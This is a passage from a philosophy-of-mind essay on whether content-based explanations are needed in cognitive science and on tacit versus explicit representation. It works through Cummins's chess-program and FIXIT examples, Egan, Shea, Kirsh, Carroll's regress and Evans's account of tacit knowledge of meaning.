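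The philosopher Ned Block replied that if we should give up content because syntax describes the causes in finer detail, then by the same reasoning we should give up syntax for physics and chemistry. Ramsey finds this reply misplaced because Stich was comparing two ways of classifying the same symbols, whereas Block's objection concerns a move to smaller and smaller parts.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offers another reply, that we cannot see Mary's behaviour as rational unless we give content to her internal states. Ramsey asks what "rational" means. If it means that her states follow the rules of logic or lead to appropriate behaviour, a syntactic account can explain this too. If it means that she acts on beliefs and desires, Pylyshyn has assumed that psychology needs states with content, which is what Stich denies.

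Cummins answers that the challenge rests on a mistake about what representations are for. Stich looks for a way that content helps cause behaviour and finds none. But on the Tower Bridge picture, causes belong to the lower span, and the role of content is to show that the causal process is a case of adding or reasoning. A complete description of an adding machine's wheels would explain why "5" appears after certain keys are pressed, but it would not show that five is the right answer. Cummins compares an interpretation to a pair of glasses that filter out whatever is irrelevant to a problem. A physicist solving a problem about a pool table can ignore the colours of the balls and see only arrows that represent their momentum.

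This answer works if psychologists want to explain capacities such as adding and inferring, which we can describe only in terms of content. A follower of Stich could reply that psychologists should explain only movements and the internal states that cause them. I think Cummins has the better argument for arithmetic, since nobody who wanted to know how a calculator adds would be satisfied with an account that never mentioned numbers.

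### Ramsey's demand for a job description

Cummins's answer explains why theorists interpret a system's states, but it may let too many states count as representations. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, complains that cognitive scientists often call a state a representation when they mean only that it lies on the causal path from stimulus to response. He asks them to explain how a state functions as a representation in a physical system, which he calls the *job description challenge*.

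He compares this with a biologist who claims to have found a pump in an organ but, when asked what the structure does, says only that it absorbs a chemical. A pump moves material from one place to another, so the structure sounds more like a sponge. Similarly, a state that merely passes on a signal, which Ramsey calls a "mere causal relay", does nothing that we would recognise as representing.

Meeting this challenge is different from explaining what gives a state its particular content. A compass needle indicates magnetic north because its position depends on where magnetic north is, but it serves as a representation because travellers use it to find which way they are facing. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone uses the needle this way. A brain has no traveller inside it to read its signals, so a theory must include some mechanical equivalent. If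 the theory relies on an inner reader who understands the signals, the same problem remains for that reader.

We can take the intentional stance even towards a rock, so being able to take it towards a system is not enough to meet Ramsey's demand. He thinks many classical, symbol-processing theories do meet it, because the internal states they posit can represent as maps do. He thinks most of the newer theories, including those based on neural networks, do not.

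One of Ramsey's own examples shows how hard the demand is to apply. A toy car gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a rudder follows a groove of the same shape and turns the wheels. He counts the groove as a representation of the tunnel. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, points out that the car cannot handle any other track, and she cites François Tonneau's objection that by the same standard a key would represent a lock. Matching structure alone seems too weak a test, and Egan doubts that intuitions about such gadgets will show how representations work in theories of the mind.

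### Egan's view that everyday content is a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan starts from a picture of the adder much like Cummins's but separates two kinds of content. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2013) illustrates them with a filter from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. The filter takes in the brightness at each point of the image on the retina, and its output helps later stages find the edges of objects. If a row of brightness values is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 40, −40, 0. The change of sign from 40 to −40 marks the sudden change in brightness. Marr's filter does something similar in two dimensions, with some blurring to smooth the image.

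The states of this filter have *mathematical content*, since they represent the calculation's numerical inputs and outputs. They also have what Egan calls *cognitive content* when a vision scientist describes them as representing light or edges. The mathematical content is essential to the theory because it specifies which function the mechanism computes. The same mechanism could compute the same function in a different environment, or even in a hearing system, where its states would not represent anything visual.

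Egan illustrates the difference with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states track edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate tracks shadows, which helps its owner see what is where. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would then need an appendix to learn how the mechanism helps them see edges. Egan concludes that cognitive content is a gloss that connects the computational theory to what a particular audience wants explained. The theory itself consists of the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and general facts about the environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects.

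On this view, error is relative to a task. In poor light, the mechanism may respond to a shadow as it normally does to an edge, and we then say that it misrepresents the shadow. It has still calculated its usual function correctly and has failed only at seeing, the task we wanted to explain.

The choice of cognitive content can also depend on the scientist's interests. A state in the frog's visual system makes the frog shoot out its tongue at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. In her later paper, Egan suggests that someone who studies the frog's place in its habitat may say the state represents a fly, while someone who studies its visual mechanism may prefer to say it represents a small dark moving thing. She does not think there is a further fact about which of them is right.

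However, Egan is a realist about the *vehicles* of content, the physical structures that carry it. One mapping groups physical states into vehicles according to what they do in the system, much as biologists group molecular structures into genes. A second mapping assigns contents to the vehicles, and only this one depends on explanatory interests. The vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them, which is why she denies that she is an interpretivist like Dennett.

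For Egan, a theory of a cognitive capacity posits representations if it identifies vehicles and gives them contents. This doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge as he intended it, which was to say what a representation does that a causal relay does not. On Egan's view, the difference may lie only in whether the theory interprets the state. She replies that a successful explanation of representation must eventually describe it in terms of things that are not representations, just as biochemistry explains life by processes that are not alive. That is a fair point about the final explanation, but Ramsey can still ask why scientists should give content to some of these processes but not others.

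### Shea's realism about content

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) argues that contents do more than help us follow a theory. He thinks that even when neuroscientists can identify the neural causes of a piece of behaviour, they need content to understand why that neural activity produces that behaviour. One of his examples is deciding how much pasta to cook. He thinks about how many people are coming and how much each of them needs, which he puts at 150 grams, so for four people he cooks 600 grams. A description of his neurons might explain why his hand stops pouring at 600 grams, but it would explain why everyone gets enough to eat only if it also related his internal states to the guests and the pasta.

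Shea ties content to *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system reliably produces and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. A state gets its content from a relation to the world that the system exploits to produce such an outcome. One such relation is correlation, as when a state regularly occurs when food is present. Another is structural correspondence, as in the rat's hippocampus, where relations between the activity of different cells match relations between places. On this account, scientists can discover what a state represents, and they can be wrong about it. Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states to focus on simpler representations, such as those that help us keep our balance.

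Cummins had already objected to earlier attempts to select contents by their function. Suppose a robot picks up rubbish successfully, and we can interpret its internal states as representing either objects in its surroundings or a matching set of numbers. Both interpretations apply to the same physical states, so selection for success could not have favoured one content over the other. A realist can reply that only the first interpretation helps to explain the success. The robot picks up rubbish because its states correspond to where the rubbish is, not because they correspond to numbers. This reply works well against the numerical interpretation but less well for the frog, since flies, food and small dark moving things all help to explain how the frog gets fed.

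The dispute between Egan and Shea is therefore narrower than it looks. Egan includes the correlations between internal states and the environment in her computational theory, and she agrees that they help to explain an organism's success. But she thinks they can't fix a single content unless the theorist's interests also play a part. Shea thinks the relations that explain success can fix content without appeal to those interests. This may be harder to show for the state that triggers a frog's tongue than for a rat's map of a maze.

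### What separates these explanations from attribution

If Cummins and Egan are right, representation-based explanation is partly a matter of interpretation, so we can't distinguish it from attribution simply by saying that one reports facts and the other interprets. They differ in what is interpreted, because an attribution can rest on behaviour alone, whereas a representation-based explanation has to make sense of the steps between particular internal states.

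Two machines can add 27 and 35 in different ways. One works in columns. It adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 62. The other starts at 27 and counts up by one 35 times. The description "It thinks that the answer is 62" fits both equally well. But to explain the column machine, we interpret one of its internal states as a carried ten, which implies that the machine should give 52 if that state is forced to zero. The counting machine has no such state, and if it misses a count, it will give 61. It will also take nearly three times as long to add 95 as to add 35, while the column machine will take about the same time for both. We could test these predictions without settling whether the numbers stand for single socks or pairs of socks.

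The boundary is less clear when an attribution also interprets internal states. Biehl and Virgo's account lets us interpret the counter in the betting machine as a degree of belief. The machine only adds and subtracts one, though, and we have to raise 4 to a power to get the probability. This resembles the case where the user multiplied by 2π. But a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, and we don't say that its user does the multiplying. Perhaps the counter likewise represents odds on an unfamiliar scale. To decide between these descriptions, we would need the definition of directness that Cummins could not supply.

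This difficulty doesn't arise with Cummins's imaginary program CHESS, which by stipulation has no vehicle for the content that the queen should come out early. The program's representations of pieces and squares can explain each of its moves. If "It thinks it should get its queen out early" explains anything further, it must do so in some other way.

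## Information a system has but nowhere represents

A system can have information because of the order in which it does things or the surroundings in which it does them, even when no token in it carries that information. Cummins calls these *control-implicit* and *domain-implicit* information. Both occur in ordinary programs, and either could explain a chess program's early queen moves.

### Information in the order of steps

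Cummins imagines a program that finds faults in electrical circuits and tests the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When the program is executing the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is sound, because it could not have reached that instruction otherwise. It need not have stored "power supply OK" anywhere in memory, and programmers routinely rely on this.

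If the program also stored a token meaning "supply OK", a routine that prints a report for the customer could read it an hour later. Without the token, the information only lets the steps after the test safely assume that the supply is sound. If a programmer moves the capacitor test to the front, the program loses the information at that step, although nobody has deleted anything from its memory.

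The computer does hold a token here, the number of the next instruction, but that number stands for a place in the program. The computer uses it to fetch the instruction, and no process uses it to get information about the power supply.

### Information in the surroundings

Cummins illustrates domain-implicit information with directions to his house, such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." Someone who follows them from the right starting point will arrive at his door, so they are enough to locate the house, but they don't state where it is.

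A reader also cannot always infer the location from the directions and the starting point. The reader could do so from "Go 400 metres north, then 200 metres east". But if the directions mention only left and right turns and the number of junctions and houses to pass, the location they lead to depends on how the streets run. Given such directions to Cummins's house and to Paul's, a reader could not tell whether the two men live in the same place without walking both routes or tracing them on a map.

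We can still reasonably say that the directions contain information about where Cummins lives, because a visitor who follows them and ends up at the bus depot can complain that he gave her the wrong information. Directions that rely on parked cars depend even more on the surroundings. They usually work if the neighbours have come home by half past six and parked in front of their houses, and visitors set out after seven. On evenings when the cars are not there, the same directions lead visitors to the deli.

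### Three programs that bring the queen out early

A chess program could bring its queen out early for either of these reasons, or because it has the goal of doing so. The *goal-setting program* is the version of CHESS that constructs the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN when circumstance C arises early in the game.

The *aggressive program* considers its pieces in order of value, starting with the pawns, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lesser one. Cummins warns that this would be a very bad way to build a chess program. The scoring, which its designers worked out mainly for the middle and end of the game, rewards aggression, and few early moves are aggressive enough to be acceptable. The program may therefore turn to its queen early, even though the search order seems a good way to keep the queen at home until it is needed.

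We can make this sketch concrete by supposing that a move is acceptable if the moved piece then attacks at least two enemy pieces or pawns. White and Black have each opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares. None of White's pawn, knight or bishop moves now attacks more than one enemy piece or pawn, and the rooks can't move. But the queen can go to h5, where it attacks three pawns, so the program brings the queen out on its second move.

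The *centre program* has tactics for taking early control of the middle of the board, but they aren't very good. Strong opponents exploit them by attacking its knights, which it can protect only by bringing out its queen.

| Program | What it represents as the queen comes out | Against opponents who leave its knights alone | A change that would keep the queen at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | The position, the ratings of the pieces and the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN | The queen still comes out whenever the triggering circumstance arises | Delete the goal each time the program constructs it |
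| Aggressive | The position and the score of each move | The queen still comes out | In the opening, accept moves that attack only one thing |
| Centre | The position, the central squares and the threats to its knights | The queen stays at home | Replace the tactics for the centre |

An observer could pick out the centre program by giving it weak opponents. To tell the other two apart, he could set up an early position where a knight can attack two pieces at once. The aggressive program would move the knight, while the goal-setting program would still try to bring out its queen.

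All three programs must at some point construct a token for the particular move they make, such as queen from d1 to h5. This token is not enough to make "It thinks it should get its queen out early" true, because the remark describes a general policy and the token records only the chosen move. The remark fits the goal-setting program best, since its goal exists before the choice and produces it. Even for that program, "It wants to get its queen out" would be more accurate, because the goal does not specify "early", which reflects only when the circumstance arises.

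Cummins says the aggressive program comes close to Dennett's description, because it decides early in the game that only a queen move will do. By passing control to the queen moves, it in effect assumes that the other moves are not aggressive enough. But this assumption is control-implicit information, which Cummins doesn't count as a belief because it fails his conditions for one.

Cummins calls the remark misleading for a program like the centre program, because neither the programmer nor the machine ever thinks that the queen should come out early. If anyone has that goal, it is the opponent. Cummins still counts the early queen moves as a flaw in the program, and the program contains this flaw in the same way that his directions contain the location of his house.

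### Dennett's explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982) divides such cases differently. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) quotes his definition of *explicit* representation. Under this definition, the system must contain, in the functionally relevant place, a physical object that has an interpretation, such as a formula or string, and must have some mechanism for reading it. For Dennett, a system represents *implicitly* whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly.

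Dennett's third category, *tacit* representation, covers information that a system neither stores nor could deduce from what it stores. His example is a pocket calculator, which Spitzer (2016) discusses in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. When someone enters 2 + 2, the calculator displays 4 without looking up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but not the truths of arithmetic. Engineers built its circuits to conform to those truths. If it looked up each sum in a stored table instead, Spitzer says, the entries would be explicit representations.

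Suppose a chess program stores the facts that a black knight is on f6 and the white queen is on h5, along with the rule for how knights move. In Dennett's sense of "implicit", the program implicitly represents that the knight is attacking the queen. Chandler doubts that Dennett has shown how such information could explain behaviour unless the system can derive it and so make it explicit.

By contrast, what Cummins calls control-implicit and domain-implicit information need not follow from anything in memory. If the fault-finding program has reached a certain step, we can infer that the power supply is sound, but the program doesn't store the premise that it has reached that step. This information is closer to what Dennett calls tacit. The directions to Cummins's house fit that category less well, because they work only in his part of town, whereas a calculator's circuits make it add correctly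 anywhere. Dennett admitted that he had defined "tacit" only impressionistically and by example, so the category's exact limits are unclear.

### Kirsh on the cost of using information

Dennett's definition of explicit representation requires a readable object. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that we should also consider how information becomes available for use. He describes computation as making implicit information explicit. When we work out that the cube root of 125 is 5, we move from a description that is not explicitly about 5 to one that is. The expression "∛125" is readable, but we have to compute its value before we can use it as a 5.

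*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) explains that Kirsh began with the features that make printed words seem explicit. Words have a definite location and meaning, they keep that meaning when we move them, and people who know the language understand them directly. Kirsh replaced these features with conditions on processing. A system must be able to separate its symbols easily, identify them trivially and read them in *constant time*, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow with the amount of material. What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it activates within that time.

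A chess program that stores the position as a table of sixty-four squares needs more computation to obtain some pieces of information than others. Finding out what stands on d1 takes one look-up. Finding the white queen may take sixty-four, unless the program also keeps a list of where each piece is. Whether White can force mate in five moves depends on the position and the rules of chess, but working it out may take millions of steps. By Dennett's definition, the contents of the squares are explicit and the forced mate is implicit. If we measure explicitness by the amount of computation needed, all these pieces of information belong on a single scale.

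But measuring only the effort needed to use information gives a strange result for the fault-finder. Its information about the power supply takes no effort to use, because the capacitor test just goes ahead, yet no other routine can use it. The philosopher Andy Clark, whose view Steiner groups with Kirsh's, adds a second measure, the variety of ways in which a system can use the information. On these two measures, the fault-finder's information is easy to use but has only one use. The location of Cummins's house is hard to extract from the directions, and the directions are little help except for getting there.

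Steiner objects that views of this kind confuse how a structure carries information with what the rest of the system can do with it. Some brain processes use information that most other processes can't access. Steiner thinks such information can still be explicit if a distinct structure has the function of carrying it. Chandler also objects that parsing a formula of predicate logic takes more than constant time. Kirsh's test might therefore exclude formulae like those in Fodor's inner code, which are supposed to be the clearest examples of explicit representation.

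On Steiner's reading, Kirsh still considers a distinct physical structure necessary, but not sufficient. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) likewise keeps a structural requirement while treating explicitness as a matter of degree. This seems the most useful compromise. The fault-finder represents "supply OK" if and only if it has a token for that fact, and how hard the token is to read affects how useful the representation is.

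### Whether inexplicit information explains anything

Cummins holds that inexplicit information has an essential role in explaining behaviour. A sceptic could reply that such information is only a theorist's description. The position, the aggressive program's scoring rule and the order in which it considers its pieces already explain why the queen went to h5. If we add that the program "assumes" its other moves are too timid, we haven't found another cause.

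Fodor's view supports the sceptic, since he held that a belief or desire can cause behaviour only through an explicit representation of its content. Chandler reports that Fodor drew a comparison with water. People once called all sorts of liquids "water", but chemists discovered that H2O gave them the properties people cared about, such as quenching thirst. Fodor thought that explanations by belief and desire similarly depend on internal representations, and that attributing a belief or desire explains nothing if the system has no such representation. He also denied that planets know Kepler's laws, because no state that represents those laws causes the planets' motion.

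The sceptic's argument is weaker against the fault-finder. The program's information about the power supply explains why it can diagnose capacitors correctly without testing the supply again, and why it might start to report good capacitors as faulty if someone reversed the order of the tests. The program depends on the test order whether or not a theorist describes that dependence.

But if dependence were enough, we would have to credit the program with too much information. When it reaches the capacitor test, at least a few thousandths of a second must have passed since it started, but this fact plays no part in its diagnosis. Chandler makes a similar complaint about Robert Hadley's definition of implicit representation, on which a structure implicitly represents whatever we can derive from a true description of it and accurate science. On that definition, the tyre marks on an animal killed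 on the road might implicitly represent a particular model of Michelin tyre.

A *teleological* account avoids this by appealing to function. Spitzer adopts Dretske's requirement that a representation have the function of carrying information about what it represents. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have that function. The fault-finder's designers put the capacitor test second to make sure the power supply was sound, not to let time pass, so the relevant content is "the supply is sound".

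Natural selection can provide functions too. A female cricket finds a male by walking towards his song. Clark describes research by Barbara Webb that suggests a simpler mechanism for this than recognising the song, locating its source and planning a route. The female's tracheal tube is suited to transmitting songs at her own species' frequency, and each burst of song sets off one episode of turning and walking, so repeated bursts correct her course. Clark concludes that she manages without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, because selection for this task presumably produced the mechanism.

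They agree about the mechanism and differ mainly over what to call a representation. Spitzer says that a tacit representation is just whatever gives the system its ability, and that the system doesn't use it in the way it uses an explicit one. If a representation has to be something that a system's processes use, the cricket has inexplicit information about how to find a mate but does not represent it.

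Chandler uses function to define tacit beliefs and desires. An organism tacitly believes that certain conditions hold if one of its traits relies on them to perform its function and nothing in the organism has the function of triggering the trait only when they hold. It tacitly desires the outcome that a trait has the function of producing if no internal state has the function of triggering the trait in the right conditions. Planets have no tacit beliefs about Kepler's laws because their motion has no function. The fault-finder is an awkward case because it contains a test that lets the capacitor check go ahead only when the supply is sound. Read literally, the definition seems to make the fault-finder's belief about the supply explicit, even though no token carries it.

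Chandler treats the chess remark as a case of tacit desire, on the grounds that the program's designers meant it to bring the queen out early. But Cummins describes the early queen moves as a side effect of scoring meant for later in the game. They have no function, so Chandler's definition should not count them as tacitly desired.

The aggressive program's scoring rule works properly only when the lesser pieces have plenty to attack, as they usually do in the middle game, and nothing in the program checks for this. By the definition of tacit belief, we can therefore say that the program tacitly believes the middle game has begun. This belief is false on the program's second move, which explains the mistake. Dependence alone could not give the belief this content, because the program considers queen moves whether or not the middle game has begun. A programmer trying to fix the scoring would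 also get more help from "It plays as if the middle game had begun" than from "It thinks it should get its queen out early".

A problem with fixing content by function is that two identical programs can then differ in content. Suppose another programmer tries thousands of scoring rules against weak opponents and keeps the one the aggressive program uses, because its early queen attacks win games. The two programs are identical, but early queen moves have a function only in the new one. Chandler could say that the new program tacitly desires to bring its queen out and that the other does not. Since the programs work in the same way, this difference in content can't affect how either chooses a move.

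Chandler accepts that this kind of explanation shows why a system behaves as it does rather than how. He borrows Dretske's distinction between a *triggering cause*, which sets off a behaviour, and a *structuring cause*, which explains why the system has a mechanism that responds in that way. The sceptic is then right that the content "the middle game has begun" does not trigger the queen's move to h5. The position on the board triggers the move, and the program responds to that position by executing its instructions in order. Cummins would agree about the instructions, since he says that explaining behaviour by inexplicit information always means appealing to the rules a system executes.

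## Executing a rule and knowing it

Cummins imagines a version of the chess program CHESS that contains the rule "If it is early in the game, then deploy the queen." The programmer presumably believed this was good advice, and CHESS will play as if it believed so too. But Cummins denies that CHESS thinks it should get its queen out early, because it executes the rule without representing it.

CHESS does represent the state of the game. Another of its instructions is to update the current position whenever the opponent has moved, which creates a record that other routines can read later. Executing the queen rule only gives CHESS a disposition to bring its queen out early, without creating a record of the rule. Cummins compares this disposition to a rubber band's disposition to stretch when pulled.

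Comparing the rule to a rubber band makes it look simpler than it is, because CHESS responds to an internal record that it is early in the game, and a rubber band has no such record of being pulled. If the record were wrong, the queen would come out at the wrong time. A representation-based explanation of the move would therefore cite both the record and the instruction it triggers, though only the record is a representation.

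### The repair system

Cummins develops the distinction with FIXIT, an imaginary program that finds faults in household appliances. Programmers write such programs as sets of *productions*, which are rules of the form "if C, then A". The program keeps facts about the current case in a working memory, and whenever something there matches condition C, it performs action A. FIXIT would probably have this rule:

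(R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in.

Most people start instead with the goal of getting the appliance to work and a belief:

(B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

They have to infer from B that they should check the plug. Experts skip the inference and just check it.

Cummins thinks R and B differ in what is known, whereas the usual view in AI was that they contain the same knowledge in two forms. A system with R knows what to do, but a system with B has to work it out, which requires some ability to reason from goals to means. He therefore expects the system with B to be slower and the two systems to make different sorts of errors.

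Cummins doesn't list the errors, but we can imagine some. If a battery-powered radio doesn't start, a system with only R will look for a plug. A system with B may forget to check a plug because it fails to recall B or to draw the inference. B also has other uses. Someone about to change the blade of an electric saw can infer from B that unplugging the saw will keep it from starting. R doesn't help here because it applies only to appliances that have already failed to start.

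FIXIT could have R in its memory, as a rule to consult, or in its program, as an instruction to execute. Both versions could check the same plugs. But if R were in memory, FIXIT could compare it with the results of past repairs, find that R wastes time on battery-powered appliances, and rewrite it. Cummins says designers of expert systems mostly ignore this distinction because it matters to them only if they want a system to change its own productions.

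An instruction can create a representation without being one itself. R's condition would keep matching as long as the appliance failed to start, so Cummins suggests that FIXIT write PLUG CHECKED in its memory after looking at the plug, and that R apply only when this note is absent. The note is a token that other rules can use, unlike the instruction to write it.

### Cummins's conditions for belief

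Cummins sets three necessary conditions for belief. The system must contain a representation of the world, it must be able to use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and the representation must be open to assessment against evidence.

CHESS's record of the position can meet the first two conditions, since a routine can infer from it that a knight is attacking the queen. Cummins adds that the record is open to evidential assessment only if CHESS is a learner. On a strict reading, then, a program that copies each move into its table and never checks the result has no beliefs even about where its pieces are. The queen instruction would fail even a much weaker standard, because CHESS can't combine it with other facts to draw conclusions, and losing its queen in a hundred games would give it no reason to doubt the instruction.

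A common reply is that CHESS has *procedural knowledge* of the rule, because it knows how to play. We say that people know how to do things even when they can't state the rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a swimmer who knows how to swim but need not know that she kicks 75 times a minute. This example supports Cummins more than his critics, because it separates having an ability from knowing the propositions that describe it. He accepts that a system with R in memory can be said to have procedural knowledge, but says that this is not knowledge of the rules the system executes.

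### Who reads the program file

The queen rule may still exist as a token somewhere in the computer. If CHESS runs on a general-purpose machine, its program may be stored in a file on disk, and a separate program called an *interpreter* reads the file and carries out its instructions. Cummins argues that the file is a database for the interpreter and not for CHESS. CHESS's routines read the table of pieces but not the file.

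Engineers could also build CHESS directly into a circuit. It would play as before, but with no program text for an interpreter to read. Cummins says such a machine merely "embodies" its program. Its play and reasoning would not have changed, so it would be strange to say that CHESS believed the queen rule while an interpreter ran it and lost the belief when engineers built it into a chip.

The computer that contains both CHESS and the interpreter doesn't believe the queen rule either, even if it represents whatever the interpreter represents. The interpreter only carries out the rule, and nothing in the computer uses it as a premise or tests it against the results of games. Cummins's conclusion about belief therefore holds even if we treat CHESS and the interpreter as one system. The conclusion would change if a programmer gave CHESS a routine that opened the file, compared the queen rule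 with the results of past games and deleted it if it did badly. The same text would then be a representation for CHESS as well as for the interpreter.

### Carroll's regress

Cummins notes that storing a rule in memory does not get it executed, because the system must somehow pass control to it. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, shows why storing further rules can't solve this problem. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He asks Achilles to make him accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other.

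Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write it in his notebook as a third premise, but still doesn't accept the conclusion. The Tortoise then needs a statement that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

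A computer that could only store sentences would be in the Tortoise's position. With "P" and "if P then Q" in memory, it would still need a routine to write "Q". Storing the sentence "whenever you have P and if P then Q, write Q" would only add a third sentence to memory, and the computer would still have no routine to write "Q". One interpreter can read the program of another, but eventually the machine's circuits have to act without following a stored description of what to do.

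The regress shows that a system can't execute every rule by consulting a representation of it. It doesn't show which rules a system does execute this way. A programmer could have stored the queen rule in memory for CHESS to look up.

But the regress does count against a common argument that speakers must know the rules of their language. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different grammars that allow the same sentences. Both grammars fit the way all the boys speak, but each guides only the group that learned from it. According to the argument, a rule that guides someone must help cause what they do, and it can do so only if they know it. The regress shows that a rule can't always have to be known to be a cause. CHESS is also a counterexample, since the instruction its circuits embody helps cause its queen moves without CHESS representing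 it.

### Fodor's case for tacit knowledge

Fodor (1968) was willing to say that people know the instructions behind their skills. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* pictures a little man in the head who follows instructions for tying shoes. The little man stands in for mental faculties that no psychologist could yet describe, and the explanation lies in the instructions. He has pamphlets on tying shoes and speaking Latin, but Fodor insisted that he has none on speaking Latin well. If speaking Latin well needed its own instructions, then following those well would need further instructions, and so on without end.

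People can rarely say what these instructions are, so Fodor proposed a test that doesn't require them to. He held that if the best possible simulation of a person ties its shoes by running through a certain sequence of operations, then the person tacitly knows that this is how to tie one's shoes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he relied on the principle that like effects have like causes. If a machine produces the same behaviour as a person by following certain instructions, we may infer that the person follows them too.

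The inference is risky if the simulation and the person share only their final results, as the column-adding and counting machines do. Fodor would need the simulation to match the person's delays and mistakes as well.

Even a perfect match would show only that the person and the machine execute the same instructions. The version of CHESS that runs on an interpreter and the version built into a circuit simulate each other's play perfectly, but only the interpreted version has a program text that can be read. Fodor answered the question of whose knowledge it is by saying that whatever the little man has "is yours". Cummins denies that whatever the interpreter has also belongs to CHESS, and the hardwired version has no interpreter whose knowledge CHESS could share.

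### Evans's hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a kind of tacit knowledge that doesn't require a text anywhere. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes and criticises the proposal. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

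One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21. Ten specify whom the names refer to, and ten specify what the predicates are true of. The remaining axiom is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the person named. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so asking what the sentences mean isn't enough to tell us which theory a fluent speaker tacitly knows.

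Evans defined tacit knowledge of an axiom as a disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if, whenever he hears "a" with a predicate he tacitly understands, he judges the sentence true if and only if that predicate's condition holds of John. For "Fa", the condition is that John is bald. Evans took a disposition to be an underlying state that causes such judgements. Under the 100-axiom theory, the speaker has 100 separate states. Under the 21-axiom theory, he has 20, one for each word. Understanding a sentence involves two of these 20 states, and each state contributes to understanding ten sentences.

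The two theories make different predictions about learning and loss. Suppose a learner hears "F" with all ten names and "a" with the other nine predicates, and somebody explains what each of these 19 sentences means. The learner can then work out the meaning of every word.

| | 100 separate states | 20 shared states |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences understood after the 19 lessons | 19 | 100 |
| Sentences lost if damage destroys one state | 1 | 10 |

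Evans thought that neurophysiology could eventually settle the question. Until then, he would see strong evidence for the shared states if learners understood new combinations of familiar words, and if people who stopped understanding one sentence also tended to stop understanding others that contain the same word.

Wright agrees that such findings would be highly significant but doubts that they favour the 21-axiom theory, because we could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that one neural state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains "a". He also asks why Evans has 21 axioms but only 20 states. The dispositions for names and predicates already ensure that the speaker combines them correctly, so the axiom about combining them describes no further disposition.

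### Davies and Peacocke on shared causes

In 1987, Martin Davies developed Evans's suggestion into what Heal (1994) called the best account then available. Davies requires the causes of a speaker's understanding to match the way the theory derives the meanings of sentences. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state must help explain why the speaker understands each of them. For example, the derivations for "Fa" and "Ga" both use the axiom for "a", so one state must contribute to understanding both.

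This gives Wright's extra axiom something to describe. All 100 derivations use it, so a speaker who tacitly knows it must have a 21st state that contributes to understanding all 100 sentences. If damage destroyed that state, he would understand none of them, even if the states for the 20 words were intact. But being a common cause is not enough to make a state tacit knowledge of the axiom. A working ear also contributes to understanding every spoken sentence, and nobody would credit it with information about how names and predicates combine.

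Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, adds a requirement about information, at what he calls "level 1.5". The number refers to Marr's levels of analysis, which McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, lists as the computational, the algorithmic and the implementational. Level 1 specifies the function a system computes, level 1.5 specifies the information its algorithm draws on, and level 2 specifies the algorithm itself.

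Suppose one program looks up whole sentences of Evans's language in a list of 100 meanings. Another looks up the name, then the predicate, and combines the results. They compute the same function but draw on different information, so they differ at level 1.5. A third program looks up the predicate before the name. Its algorithm differs from the second program's, but it draws on the same information.

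This helps answer Wright's question about why we should mention meanings. His expanded list records that one state contributes to the ten sentences containing "a" and that each of those sentences is about John, but it doesn't connect these two facts. If we say that the state carries the information that "a" refers to John, we explain why all ten sentences are about him. We can also predict that a speaker who learns a new predicate meaning "is tall" from a sentence about Harry will be able to understand it when he hears it with "a". We can't predict this from the list without adding another entry.

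### Whether this is knowledge

None of this shows that the speaker believes the axioms, and Evans did not think that speakers do. He wrote that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". A person who believes some food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from her family, feed it to an enemy or take a little each day to build up immunity. A rat that got ill from the food will only avoid it. Wright can't think of any desire that would lead a speaker to use a tacitly known axiom for anything other than understanding sentences.

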